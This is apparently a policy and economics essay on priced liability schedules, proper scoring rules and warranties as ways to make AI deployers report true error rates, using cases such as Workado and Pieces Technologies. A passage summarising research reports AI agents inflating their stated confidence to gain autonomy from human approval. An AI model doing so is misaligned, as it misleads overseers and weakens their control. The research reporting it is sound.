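# Priced Liability Schedules as a Way to Reveal the Error Rates of Deployed AI

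## Priced liability schedules and the accuracy claims they are meant to test

A priced liability schedule is a table, fixed in advance, of what a deployer pays for each harmful error its AI system makes. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on real cases, as distinct from the developer who built it. A harmful error is a wrong output that causes a type of loss listed in the table. The simplest schedule has a single price. Others charge more for severe harm, more per error as errors mount up, or more when the system errs more often than the deployer said it would. Compensating people for their losses is reason enough to consider a schedule. A schedule might also give deployers a reason to state their error rates honestly, but that is much less certain.

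Suppose a company (the deployer) runs a triage tool under contract for a hospital (the buyer). The tool is software that ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need a doctor. It handles 100,000 cases a year, and its true error rate, the long-run share of real cases in which it makes a harmful error, is 2%. Each year it therefore leaves about 2,000 patients worse off, for instance by ranking a heart attack below a sprained wrist. The company would like to advertise a rate of 1%. That would be its claimed error rate, the rate it states in a contract, filing or advertisement before the tool is used. The difference between the two rates is about 1,000 patients a year. Allianz's *AI Risk* makes the general point that even a small error rate produces many incidents once a system runs at scale.

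### What the deployer knows

The company has records of earlier cases, perhaps from several hospitals, and can compare each of the tool's rankings with what later happened to the patient. A hospital considering the purchase has the brochure and maybe a short trial, and a regulator has whatever the company files. Patients know even less, since they may never learn that software was used in the decision. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, lists that ignorance among the reasons why people with a valid claim may not bring it. The agency also quotes the software firm Salesforce, which argued that the customer who deploys a tool knows the risk to the people affected and that Salesforce does not. This is probably true of general-purpose tools, though Salesforce had an obvious interest in saying it.

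Some of this private knowledge concerns which cases go wrong. Suppose three quarters of the hospital's patients are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are elderly people with several illnesses, with an error rate of 5%. The overall rate is then 2%. A company that tested only routine patients would correctly measure 1% and could advertise that figure without inventing anything. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) bases a regulatory proposal on the observation that a benchmark score describes a model under one test protocol, while the failure rate in a deployment depends on the mix of cases there. The paper also proves that misdescribing the mix can shift the apparent rate by no more than the share of cases misdescribed, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. For the triage tool, that limit is 25% times four percentage points, or one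 point, which is the full gap between 2% and 1%.

Adverse selection arises when one side of a deal knows its own quality and the other does not. If hospitals cannot tell a tool with a 1% error rate from one with a 2% error rate, they will pay much the same for either, and the company that spent money on making the better tool gets nothing for that spending. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the same mechanism in a voluntary compensation fund for AI harms, where developers of the safest systems may leave rather than subsidise riskier competitors, leaving the fund with the worst risks.

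Moral hazard concerns conduct rather than quality, because a party takes less care when someone else bears the loss. After the contract starts, the company decides how often to update the tool, how many nurses review its rankings and how quickly to investigate complaints, and the hospital sees little of this. Haykel expects the same problem in compensation funds, because a developer has less reason to spend on safety when a common pool compensates its victims.

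A deployer also cannot easily see how carefully its own staff check the AI's output. If a tool errs in 2% of cases, a nurse who approves every ranking unread will be right 98% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays human checkers in simple proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to keep them making any real effort grows at least on the order of 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Halving the rate from 2% to 1% therefore roughly doubles the minimum payment. Under more elaborate formulas that reward accuracy alone, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. A company facing a price per error would need some other way to make its reviewers read the output, such as checking directly whether they did.

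### Two advertised rates that regulators challenged

Workado, an Arizona company, sold software for telling AI-written text from human writing. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and, from September 2023, charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was their result on academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

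When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it compared the advertised 98% with 53% and called the product no better than a coin toss. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 98.3% is the share of all texts that the model classified correctly, whereas the 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that it identified. The overall accuracy comparable to the 98.3% is 74.5%. That is still an error rate of 25.5%, fifteen times the 1.7% that the advertisement implied.

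The students had published all these results online. Workado may never have known its own error rate on marketing copy, and its business gave it little reason to find out. So a payment rule has to address ignorance as well as lying, by making it expensive for a company to state a number it has not checked.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) summarises a settlement order that bars efficacy claims without competent and reliable evidence. The order also requires Workado to publish a description of that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The summary mentions no refund or other payment. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the FTC later approved the final order by a vote of 3-0.

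The earlier case is closer to the triage tool. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a statement that the software has made up. In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" and reached a settlement with it. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its rate and stressed that the settlement was not financial. Nobody outside the company, then, has established the true rate.

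Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised error rate applies per summary, it implies at most about 54 seriously wrong ones, or one in 100,000. A hospital that checked 10,000 summaries would expect to find none, and would probably find none even if the true rate were five times the advertised maximum. The claim is therefore nearly untestable for such a buyer, and the company takes little risk in advertising it.

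### When a price makes a claim informative

Suppose the triage company must pay $1,000 for each harmful error, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. It expects to pay $2 million a year. This flat price reduces moral hazard, because any precaution that prevents an error for less than $1,000 now saves the company money. But it would owe the same $2 million whether it advertises a 1% error rate, a 2% rate or no rate, and advertising the lower rate still sells more contracts.

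Now add a surcharge of $2,000 for every error beyond the number that the claim implies.

| Claimed error rate | Errors implied by the claim | Bill at a flat $1,000 per error | Bill with the surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | $2 million | $4 million |
| 2% | 2,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| 3% | 3,000 | $2 million | $2 million |

Understating the error rate now costs $2 million. The rule is crude because claiming 3% costs no more than claiming the true rate, so a nervous company would overstate its figure. A proper scoring rule fixes this by giving forecasters their best expected result when they report what they actually believe. Under either rule, the payment depends on the claim. Without that link, even a high price per error would give the company no reason to state its error rate accurately.

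A deployer can also reveal how accurate its tool is without stating an error rate. Suppose the hospital offers $15 a case to any company that accepts $1,000 of liability per error. The liability averages $20 a case at a 2% error rate and $10 at 1%. Leaving other costs aside, a company should sign if it believes its tool errs in 1% of cases and decline if it believes the rate is 2%. If a company signs, the hospital can infer that the company believes its error rate is below 1.5%.

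If the company pays for every error, buyers have less reason to know the error rate, and some may have none. But a triage error can kill a patient, and the hospital has to decide before the tool goes live how many nurses should double-check it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the tool needs the rate just as early.

### Damages, fines and tests

Ordinary damages already put a price on errors, but only after the event and only for people who sue and win. Haykel recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, who in November 2022 asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and received wrong advice. A Canadian tribunal ruled for him in February 2024, but the public learned nothing about how many other passengers the chatbot had misled. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm and often that the defendant could have foreseen it, which is difficult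 when a developer, a deployer and a user all had a part in it. The claimant's own mistakes can also defeat the claim. By Haykel's tally, a plaintiff who is 1% at fault recovers nothing in five jurisdictions, and another 33 states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share reaches 50% or 51%. A patient who described the symptoms badly could lose on that ground. A schedule avoids most of these disputes by listing the harms and fixing the amounts beforehand, but it cannot match the award to each victim's loss as precisely as a court can.

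Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defend liability after harm as the better general tool because it scales with the damage and lets companies choose their own precautions. They think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. A schedule avoids that objection because it charges for errors that have already happened. Weil and Arnold also concede that litigation is most troublesome where injuries are common even when everyone has taken proper care, as in healthcare. That is a fair argument for a fixed table in the triage case, but a weaker one for rare catastrophes, because no one could write a sensible table for them.

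A fine for false advertising penalizes the claim rather than the errors. The regulator must first notice the claim and gather evidence against it. After a final order, the FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, whether the company understated its error rate by one percentage point or by twenty.

Mandatory testing produces a failure rate before use, and a statute can oblige a company to publish it, but the routine-patients problem recurs if the company can influence which cases are tested. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with a pass mark of 5% failures, and let each deployer declare the mix of cases from which the auditor would draw its sample. In the 421 deployments whose true failure rate was above the pass mark, an honest declaration led to a pass 0.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% for a declaration tilted as far as possible towards easy cases. These results are synthetic, and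 a real auditor might notice so strong a tilt, but deployers in the simulation faced no penalty for tilting. Weil and Arnold similarly argue, from a policy perspective, that transparency and outside evaluation both help but that neither makes a company bear the cost of the risks it creates.

### The nearest existing schemes

A brief search, up to December 2026, found no AI scheme of this exact form in force. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), a law firm's survey of practice, reports that vendors of standard AI products commonly disclaim responsibility for output, although sophisticated customers increasingly ask for measurable accuracy standards and meaningful remedies.

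Insurers have come closest to a priced liability schedule. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a policy from Mosaic and Munich Re, worth up to €15 million, that pays when a model misses an accuracy target agreed between the provider and its customer, such as catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. The payment depends on missing that target rather than on a price for each error, and the insurer pays it, so the provider bears the loss only through its premium. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* advertises a warranty of the same type. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example closer to a price per error, in which a provider guarantees that its model will catch every fraud and the insurer covers the loss from each one it misses, but nobody has to tell the customer a realistic error rate.

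The software company Cognition promises customers up to $10 million in credits if its coding agent delivers less value than they paid for (Wu, 2026, *AI should earn its keep*). The guarantee covers productivity, not harm, and Cognition's own software measures the value delivered, which is awkward for a buyer who doubts the seller's figures.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard for AI agents that handle money, under which fees are held in escrow, the provider posts collateral and an underwriter reimburses losses. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains the "guarantee gap" the standard is meant to fill: safety techniques lower the probability of failure, but users want an enforceable promise before they hand over anything important. The standard prices that promise but is not designed to elicit an honest error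 rate. deVadoss comes closer to doing so by proposing a scoring-rule penalty for deployers who misdeclare the conditions of use. However, the penalty applies only to the declared mix of cases, and none of it goes to a patient whom the tool sent to the back of the queue.

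## Choosing payments that make the honest claim the cheapest

A surcharge on errors beyond the claimed rate penalizes a company for understating its error rate, but not for overstating it. Weather forecasters had a similar problem. Under a crude grading system, a forecaster can often get a better mark by announcing something other than what he expects. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" and proposed a score that doesn't reward it. The score, for which lower is better, takes the difference between the stated probability of rain and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry, and squares it. It does the same for the stated probability of dry weather, adds the two squares, and averages the sums over all the forecasts.

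In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart, and so gave the same probability every time, would score 0.42 by saying 30% and 0.44 by saying 20%, where a lower score is better. A deployer that states one error rate for 100,000 cases is in the same position, because it only has to say how many patients the tool will misrank, not which ones.

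### Every claim as a contract

Let r be the claimed error rate and p the true one. If the company claims r, it must pay a fixed fee F(r) for each case it handles, plus a price P(r) if the case ends in a harmful error. Its average cost per case is F(r) + P(r)p. Plotted against p, this cost is a straight line that starts at F(r) and has slope P(r). Each possible claim gives a different line, so the schedule is a menu of contracts from which the company picks.

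A company that knows its true rate p picks the claim whose line is lowest at p, and C(p) is the cost of that claim. Because C is the lower edge of a set of straight lines, it is concave, meaning it can bend downwards but never upwards. The honest claim is cheapest if the line for each claim r is the lowest one where the true rate equals r. That line then touches C at r and lies on or above it everywhere else, so it is the tangent to C at r.

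The argument also runs backwards, which is how to design a schedule. Draw any rising curve C that bends downwards throughout, and for each claim charge the tangent at r:

- price per error: P(r) = C′(r), the slope of the curve at r
- fee per case: F(r) = C(r) − rC′(r), the height at which the tangent meets the left-hand axis

Such a curve lies below each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so any false claim costs more than the true one. Because the curve gets flatter as r grows, a lower claim carries a smaller fee and a higher price per error. This suits a company that expects few errors, since it will seldom expect to pay that price, while a company that expects many would rather pay a larger fee for a lower price per error.

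Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved that every honest rule has this form, apart from technical exceptions. Their curve is convex because they work with rewards rather than costs. They call a rule strictly proper when the honest report is the only best one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised such rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

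*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) reaches the same result starting from contracts. It shows that a menu is incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting honestly, when it amounts to a strictly proper scoring rule. In its setting, a statistical test also affects what the agent earns, so the menu's writer only partly controls the payoffs. An AI company's payoffs are even harder to control because they include its sales.

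### The quadratic schedule

The simplest suitable curve is C(p) = Ap − Bp²/2, where A and B are sums of money. Its tangent at a claimed error rate r gives a fee of Br²/2 per case and a price of A − Br per error. A company that claims r when the true rate is p pays Br²/2 + (A − Br)p per case on average. This is B(r − p)²/2 more than the Ap − Bp²/2 it would pay if it claimed p. The extra payment depends only on the gap between r and p, and doubling the gap quadruples it.

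With A = €10,000 and B = €200,000, the schedule looks like this:

| Claimed rate | Fee per case | Price per error | Cost per case if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €10,000 | €100 | €200 | €300 |
| 1% | €10 | €8,000 | €90 | €170 | €250 |
| 2% | €40 | €6,000 | €100 | €160 | €220 |
| 3% | €90 | €4,000 | €130 | €170 | €210 |
| 4% | €160 | €2,000 | €180 | €200 | €220 |

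The triage company pays €160 a case if it claims its true error rate of 2% and €170 if it claims 1%. Over 100,000 cases a year, the difference is €1 million. Claiming 3% costs the same extra €1 million, so the company no longer gains by overstating its error rate. For a single case, the schedule is a multiple of Brier's score plus an amount per error that does not depend on the claim.

An honest bill of €16 million a year may be more than any triage tool earns. The hospital could return €15 million as a lump sum without changing the company's incentive to be honest, because the company would get that money whatever it claimed. In Gneiting and Raftery's theory, the same is true of any payment that depends only on what happened and not on the report. A in the formula is such a payment. It affects how much money each error raises for the people harmed, but only B determines how much a lie costs.

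A and B can't be chosen entirely independently. If the company claims an error rate above A/B, here 5%, the price per error turns negative and the company would earn money by harming patients. The schedule therefore has to stop at A/B, and a tool with a higher error rate has to be offered other terms or no contract.

An honest claim costs the company least on average, but not necessarily every year. Even if the true rate is exactly 2% and the cases are independent, the yearly error count will typically differ from 2,000 by about 44. A cruder rule that fined the company whenever its count exceeded its claim would fine an honest company in roughly half of all years. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents who report their own competence. When checks are noisy, any mechanism with penalties will sometimes punish a truthful agent,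 so the paper requires only that truthful agents do well enough in expectation, which it achieves with a variant of the quadratic rule. It also shows that scoring only some of the agents does not ensure truthful reports if the unchecked ones get credit for whatever they report. A regulator therefore could not apply the schedule only to a few suspicious companies and take the others at their word.

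The quadratic schedule barely punishes lies about very low error rates. Suppose a supplier claims one error in 100,000, as Pieces Technologies did for its clinical summaries, but its true rate is five times higher. Over 5.4 million summaries, the lie would cost less than €900 under the schedule above, because the two rates differ by only 0.004 percentage points. A logarithmic schedule, in which the company pays in proportion to −ln r for each error and −ln(1 − r) for each correct case, is sensitive to the ratio between the rates instead. If it were scaled to punish small lies near 2% as heavily as the quadratic schedule does, the same lie would cost about €860,000. However, a company claiming a rate of zero would owe an infinite amount for its first error, so a logarithmic schedule needs a lowest permitted claim. For a tool with an error rate near 2%, the quadratic schedule is simpler and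 sufficient.

### Claiming a number of errors

Hospital managers and insurers may find it easier to work with a number of errors than with tangents to a curve. A bonus scheme that the Soviet Union began using for factories in 1971 would let them do this. Under the old system, factory managers had an incentive to ask for a low output target and then beat it. The new scheme let each factory choose its own target, and made the bonus depend on both the target and the result. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what target a factory should choose, and suggested in a footnote that governments might use the same scheme to get honest cost estimates from contractors. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, later offered network companies a menu of contracts with a similar purpose.

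When the scheme is reversed to apply to errors, the company claims a number of errors for the year and pays β for each one claimed. It then gets back α for each error below the claim, or pays γ for each error above it. The three amounts must satisfy α < β < γ.

To find the best claim, consider raising it by one error. If the year's count turns out not to exceed the claim, the extra unit costs β and brings back only α, a loss of β − α. If the count does exceed the claim, the company pays β for an error that would otherwise have cost γ, a saving of γ − β. The company should go on raising its claim until the expected loss equals the expected saving. If q is the probability that the count stays within the claim, this happens when q(β − α) = (1 − q)(γ − β), which gives

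q = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With α = €700, β = €1,000 and γ = €1,300, q is one half, so the company claims its median forecast. These values use the smallest margins allowed by the Soviet instructions, which set γ at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. In a year with 2,000 errors, the triage company would pay €2 million if it had made an honest claim of 2,000, and €2.3 million if it had claimed either 1,000 or 3,000.

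Raising γ to €3,700 makes q equal to 0.9, so the company claims a number of errors that it expects to exceed only one year in ten. Claiming 1,000 would now cost it €4.7 million. If the company knows its 2% rate precisely, its best claim is about 2,057. If it has only tested the tool on 1,000 cases and found 20 errors, its uncertainty is about ten times as large and its best claim is nearer 2,600. The higher surcharge therefore leads a company that is less sure of its error rate to advertise a worse figure, which may be what a hospital wants from a safety claim. But the hospital should then read the figure as a cautious upper estimate, since the average is still about 2,000.

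The formula also shows what was wrong with the simple surcharge. In Weitzman's terms, the surcharge set α and β at 1,000 and γ at 3,000, so q equals one and the company's best claim is a number it is certain never to exceed. Gneiting and Raftery later put rules of Weitzman's type into a larger family that elicits any chosen percentile of a forecast, whereas the quadratic schedule elicits the average.

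Weitzman shows that if the company can prevent an excess error for less than γ, the cost of prevention replaces γ in the formula. The company therefore claims a lower number and then works to meet it.

### When a lower claim also brings in business

These calculations assume that the claim affects only the bill. Suppose each percentage point of claimed accuracy also earns the triage company €5 a case. Under the quadratic schedule, understating its error rate by d points earns the company 5d euros a case and costs it 10d². An understatement of 0.1 points therefore earns 50 cents and costs 10 cents. The most profitable understatement is 0.25 points, so the company advertises an error rate of 1.75% instead of its true 2%. It earns an extra €1.25 a case and pays an extra 62.5 cents, which leaves it €62,500 a year better off than if it had told the truth.

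No choice of B can remove the problem. The company's bill is at its minimum at the honest claim, so the cost curve is flat there, but the sales curve is not. The gain from a small lie is therefore first-order and the cost second-order. Halving the lie halves the gain but quarters the cost, so some small lie is always profitable. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) derives a second-order loss for a different family of strictly proper rules, so the quadratic form is not the cause.

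A larger B reduces the shading, and multiplying B by ten would cut it to 0.025 points. But A would also have to rise tenfold to keep the price per error from turning negative below 5%, and a company that claimed 2% would then owe €60,000 per error instead of €6,000. Few small companies could pay that, and a bill does not deter a company that cannot pay it or whose contract caps it.

The same temptation affects Weitzman's scheme differently. A point of accuracy is 1,000 errors, and €5 a case is €500,000 a year, so each error left out of the claim brings in €500. The company therefore behaves as if β were €1,500. If γ is €1,300, omitting an error saves the company €1,500 and costs it at most €1,300, so it claims zero errors. If γ is €3,700, q falls from 0.9 to 0.73, and a company that knows its error rate lowers its claim only from about 2,057 errors to 2,028. For a well-informed company, a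 scheme with fixed amounts per error can therefore withstand a moderate temptation better than the quadratic schedule does. But it fails completely once the temptation exceeds γ − β, and the hospital may not know when that has happened.

The hospital could cancel the outside reward. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2012) uses a compensation payment to offset experts' interest in the decision their forecast will influence. For the triage company, the equivalent is a charge of €5 a case for each point of claimed accuracy. Alternatively, the hospital could leave the reward in place and correct the claims for it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that a linear reward shifts reports without destroying information, as long as the best report is not at the edge of the permitted range. The hospital could therefore add 0.25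 points to every claim. Both remedies require the hospital to know what a lower figure is worth to the supplier, including in sales to other hospitals, and I expect few hospitals know that.

Buyers often accept only suppliers whose claimed error rate meets a target, so a supplier that claims a higher rate gets no contract. If the hospital insists on 1%, the triage company has to understate its error rate by a full percentage point to qualify. Doing so costs it €10 a case, and it will lie whenever the contract is worth more than €1 million a year.

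*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same conflict inside AI systems. An agent states its confidence before it acts. A scoring rule rewards it for calibration, meaning that its stated confidence equals its real chance of success, but the agent also gains when high stated confidence lets it act without human approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that any approval reward that varies with the report destroys strict properness. If the agent cannot do some tasks reliably, it cannot be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at the same time. With the Brier score and a smooth approval rule, the agent exaggerates by approximately the slope of the approval reward divided by twice the weight on calibration. This formula gave the 0.25 points above.

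In another experiment, with 540 configurations, a procedure selected among several sampled answers. The results confirmed all five hypotheses and held up on two further families of open-weight models. Selecting for the combined reward is enough to produce the exaggeration, even if nobody plans it.

Small lies are also hard to catch. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed. The hospital would have to check roughly 32,000 cases to distinguish a true rate of 2% from a claimed 1.75%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

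For buyers who only need a yes or a no, Lovén and Tarkoma propose letting companies exaggerate and setting a stricter threshold to compensate. Suppose the hospital wants every tool with a true error rate of 2% or less, and approval is worth €10 a case to the supplier. The hospital should then require a claimed rate of 1% or less. For a company with a true rate of 2%, claiming 1% costs €10 a case in expected penalties, which approval just covers. Companies with lower rates can easily afford to make the claim. At a true rate of 2.5%, the false claim would cost €22.50 a case, so the company doesn't apply. The hospital therefore approves exactly the tools it wants, even though many of the claims are false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works under every strictly proper score, whatever the distribution of true rates.

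The schedule stops working if approval is worth more than €40 a case, which is what it costs to claim a 0% error rate when the true rate is 2%. Above that value, no limit on the claimed rate will keep the worse tools out. The theorem also doesn't address the objection that a predictable lie is still a lie when the claim is public rather than part of a private tender. A patient who reads "1%" in a brochure has no way of knowing that it means "at most 2%".

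### Simulated evidence on honest declarations

deVadoss proves a similar result about the declared mix of cases. The deployer earns a fixed value if it passes the audit, and pays a quadratic penalty for the gap between the declared mix and the cases that actually arrive. Under mild conditions, no finite penalty makes an exactly truthful declaration the best choice. But the penalty does limit how much failure a false declaration can hide, and that limit shrinks as the penalty grows. deVadoss concludes that the regulator is buying "a bound on unsupported transfer, not a guarantee of honesty".

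In the 500 simulated deployments, the value of passing was 1 and the weight on the penalty varied. The share of truthful declarations was 0.024 without a penalty, 0.818 at a weight of 5, and 0.914 at a weight of 20. These shares are high even though the theorem rules out exact honesty, because the simulated deployers chose from a fixed grid of possible tilts that excluded the very small lies that are always profitable.

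The more useful result is that a weight of 5 cut the chance of passing for deployments that deserved to fail from 45.7% to about 1.2%, and a weight of 10 brought it down to the level under honest declarations. The weight needed for honesty had a median of 1.33 but a maximum of 939, so a regulator that insisted on honesty from everyone would have to set an absurdly large penalty. These simulations cover declarations of the mix of cases, not the error rate, although the routine-patients problem suggests that a hospital would want both declarations to be honest.

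*LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a quadratic score to a simulated market in which sellers describe the writing style of their language models. A false description can attract extra buyers, so honesty is a seller's best response exactly when the expected profit from those buyers is no larger than the loss in score payments. In the main simulation, with 40% of sellers inclined to misreport, the average error in the descriptions was 0.424 when buyers relied on the sellers' word, 0.147 when the platform checked the models but paid sellers a flat price, and 0.015 when the score was added. Checking accounted for most of the reduction in error, and tying payment to the result of the check removed most of the remaining error. The result assumes that sellers neither collude nor tailor their models to the check, and real sellers would have reason to try both.

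### Fear of a bad year

A company that dislikes risk will not minimise its average bill. Under the quadratic schedule, a higher claim works like insurance, because the company pays a larger fee in return for a lower price per error. Claiming 3% instead of 2% adds €1 million to the triage company's expected bill, but reduces the cost of 500 unexpected errors from €3 million to €2 million. A start-up with little cash might accept that trade. Weitzman finds the same tendency in factories, where a more risk-averse manager chooses a more cautious target.

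This pushes claims in the opposite direction from the desire for sales, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. A large supplier with hundreds of hospitals can absorb the losses from a bad year at one of them, so it will probably understate its error rate. A small supplier may overstate its error rate and lose business to a worse tool from a richer competitor.

In principle the buyer could also correct for attitudes to risk. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows how to recover a person's true belief from a distorted report if we know how that person weighs probabilities. That is hard to find out. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) describe a wide gap between the theory of eliciting beliefs and the empirical work, and note that the theory itself stresses the need for strong extra assumptions. A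 hospital can more easily reduce the risk, for instance by settling the bill over several years, than estimate how much its supplier fears it.

### Honest about what?

Even a perfect rule can only get the company to report what it believes. Brier noted in 1950 that the best constant forecast equals the actual frequency of rain, but the forecaster doesn't know that frequency beforehand and has to use his best estimate. A company that has tested its tool only on routine patients may sincerely state a 1% error rate. It would discover the mistake when the bill arrived, after the hospital had relied on the figure for a year.

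The schedule gives the company a reason to learn its error rate sooner. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* points out that such rules reward expertise as well as honesty. Under the quadratic schedule, if the company's uncertainty about its rate has a standard deviation of s, learning the exact rate before making the claim lowers its expected bill by Bs²/2 per case. For an uncertainty of half a percentage point, that is €2.50 a case, or €250,000 a year, which would pay for a serious study of past cases. For a tenth of a point, it is only €10,000 a year. The schedule therefore makes it worth replacing a guess with a decent estimate, but not worth refining that estimate much further. Under such a schedule, Workado would have had a financial reason to test its text detector itself.

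However, the company needs to predict the number of errors that the hospital will count. Shen and colleagues note that their score elicits the signal the seller expects the platform to measure, which equals the truth only if the measurement is unbiased. Likewise, if the hospital notices only half of the triage tool's harmful errors, a company that knows the true rate is 2% will pay the least by claiming 1%.

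## What a deployer reveals by accepting or refusing a guarantee

The hospital can make a single offer and see who accepts it, instead of asking the triage company to pick a number from a menu. The earlier offer, $15 a case in return for $1,000 of liability per error, has a break-even error rate of 1.5%. Changing the liability to $750 raises the break-even rate to 2%, and changing it to $1,500 lowers the rate to 1%. Any liability between $750 and $1,500 will attract a company with a 1% error rate and deter one with a 2% rate. The hospital learns whether a company believes its error rate is above or below the break-even rate, but not by how much.

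### Warranties as signals

Economists first studied this idea in consumer goods. A promise to pay for breakdowns costs a carmaker less if its cars are reliable, because it has to pay less often. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a 1977 model by Michael Spence in which many sellers compete and those with better products offer larger warranties. Buyers can infer quality from the warranty if they already know how the two are related.

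In Grossman's model, a single seller knows the product's quality and the buyer cannot check it. A full warranty leaves the buyer as well off after a failure as if the product had worked, so a fully covered buyer will pay the same price whatever the quality.

Suppose the hospital would pay up to $50 a case for a tool with full cover of $1,000 per error. The company instead proposes $46 a case with $600 of cover per error. The change costs the company $4 a case and saves it $400 per error, so it gains only if its error rate is above 1%. The hospital would bear that $400 itself, so it loses whenever the company gains. A hospital that thinks this through will turn down the cheaper deal, and Grossman concludes that every seller ends up offering full cover.

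An offer of less than full cover therefore suggests a bad tool, but an offer of full cover reveals very little. At $50 a case, a company with a 1% error rate keeps $40 after paying for its errors and one with a 2% rate keeps $30, so both sign. Full cover protects buyers in this model against poor quality, but Grossman notes that they cannot work out the seller's quality from the contract. To learn more, the hospital has to offer a price at which a bad tool would lose money, such as $15. Lowering the price makes an acceptance more informative, but fewer suppliers will accept.

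### When a guarantee misleads

Grossman assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure. A hospital can, because its nurses catch some of the tool's errors, and full cover gives it less reason to pay for those nurses. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer 2026), a paper on liability promises by experts who use AI, lists several warranty models in which buyers also influence failures. These models usually lead to partial cover, and in one of them the better seller offers the smaller warranty. Bauer sets them aside on the ground that the client does nothing to change the failure rate. That assumption fits triage poorly, since a supplier may offer half cover simply because it wants the hospital to keep watching for errors.

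A second difficulty is that some victims never claim. Golding (1982) examined this case for the FTC in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*. If only half of the harmful errors lead to a payment, a liability of $1,000 costs the company an average of $500 per error. The break-even rate rises from 1.5% to 3%, so the company with a 2% error rate now signs. The hospital can correct for this by doubling the liability, but only if it knows what share of errors goes unpaid.

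Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, expects AI to make failures harder to prove. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is common to different models, so an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the tool it reviews. Suppose a failure would ordinarily have an 85% chance of being proved, all errors are shared, and the reviewer's blind spots reduce that chance by 40%, to 51%. The promised payment would then have to be nearly twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. These values are illustrative.

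Guarantees can also mislead buyers when a supplier is new. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* shows that when a newcomer competes with an established product, the less reliable of the two may carry the longer warranty, because buyers know more about the established one. Similarly, a start-up that offers a hospital a generous guarantee may have a less reliable product than a well-known vendor that offers none.

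The evidence from consumer goods is mixed. *An investigation of consumer product warranties as market signals* tested the theory against reliability ratings from the magazine *Consumer Reports* and found that ratings and warranty terms were related for several classes of goods, as Joshua Wiener had in 1985. Three similar studies, two by Bryant and Gerner and one by Priest, did not support the theory. But the sellers wrote the warranties in all of these markets. A hospital that sets the terms itself can at least compare suppliers' answers to the same offer.

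### Staking money on a test

A warranty pays out only after someone has come to harm. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which the company stakes money on a test before approval. In the paper's introductory example, a drug company can spend $10 million on a trial that an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs passed 80% of the time, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

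The trial goes wrong because its pass mark takes no account of the prize. Bates and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on the strength of the evidence:

1. The company chooses a reward rule from those on offer.
2. It pays a stake C, which covers the cost of the test.
3. The test produces data.
4. The company receives C × E, where E is a score that the rule calculates from the data.

In the drug case, the reward is a licence to earn profits up to that amount. A hospital could likewise treat the reward as a ceiling on what the supplier may bill.

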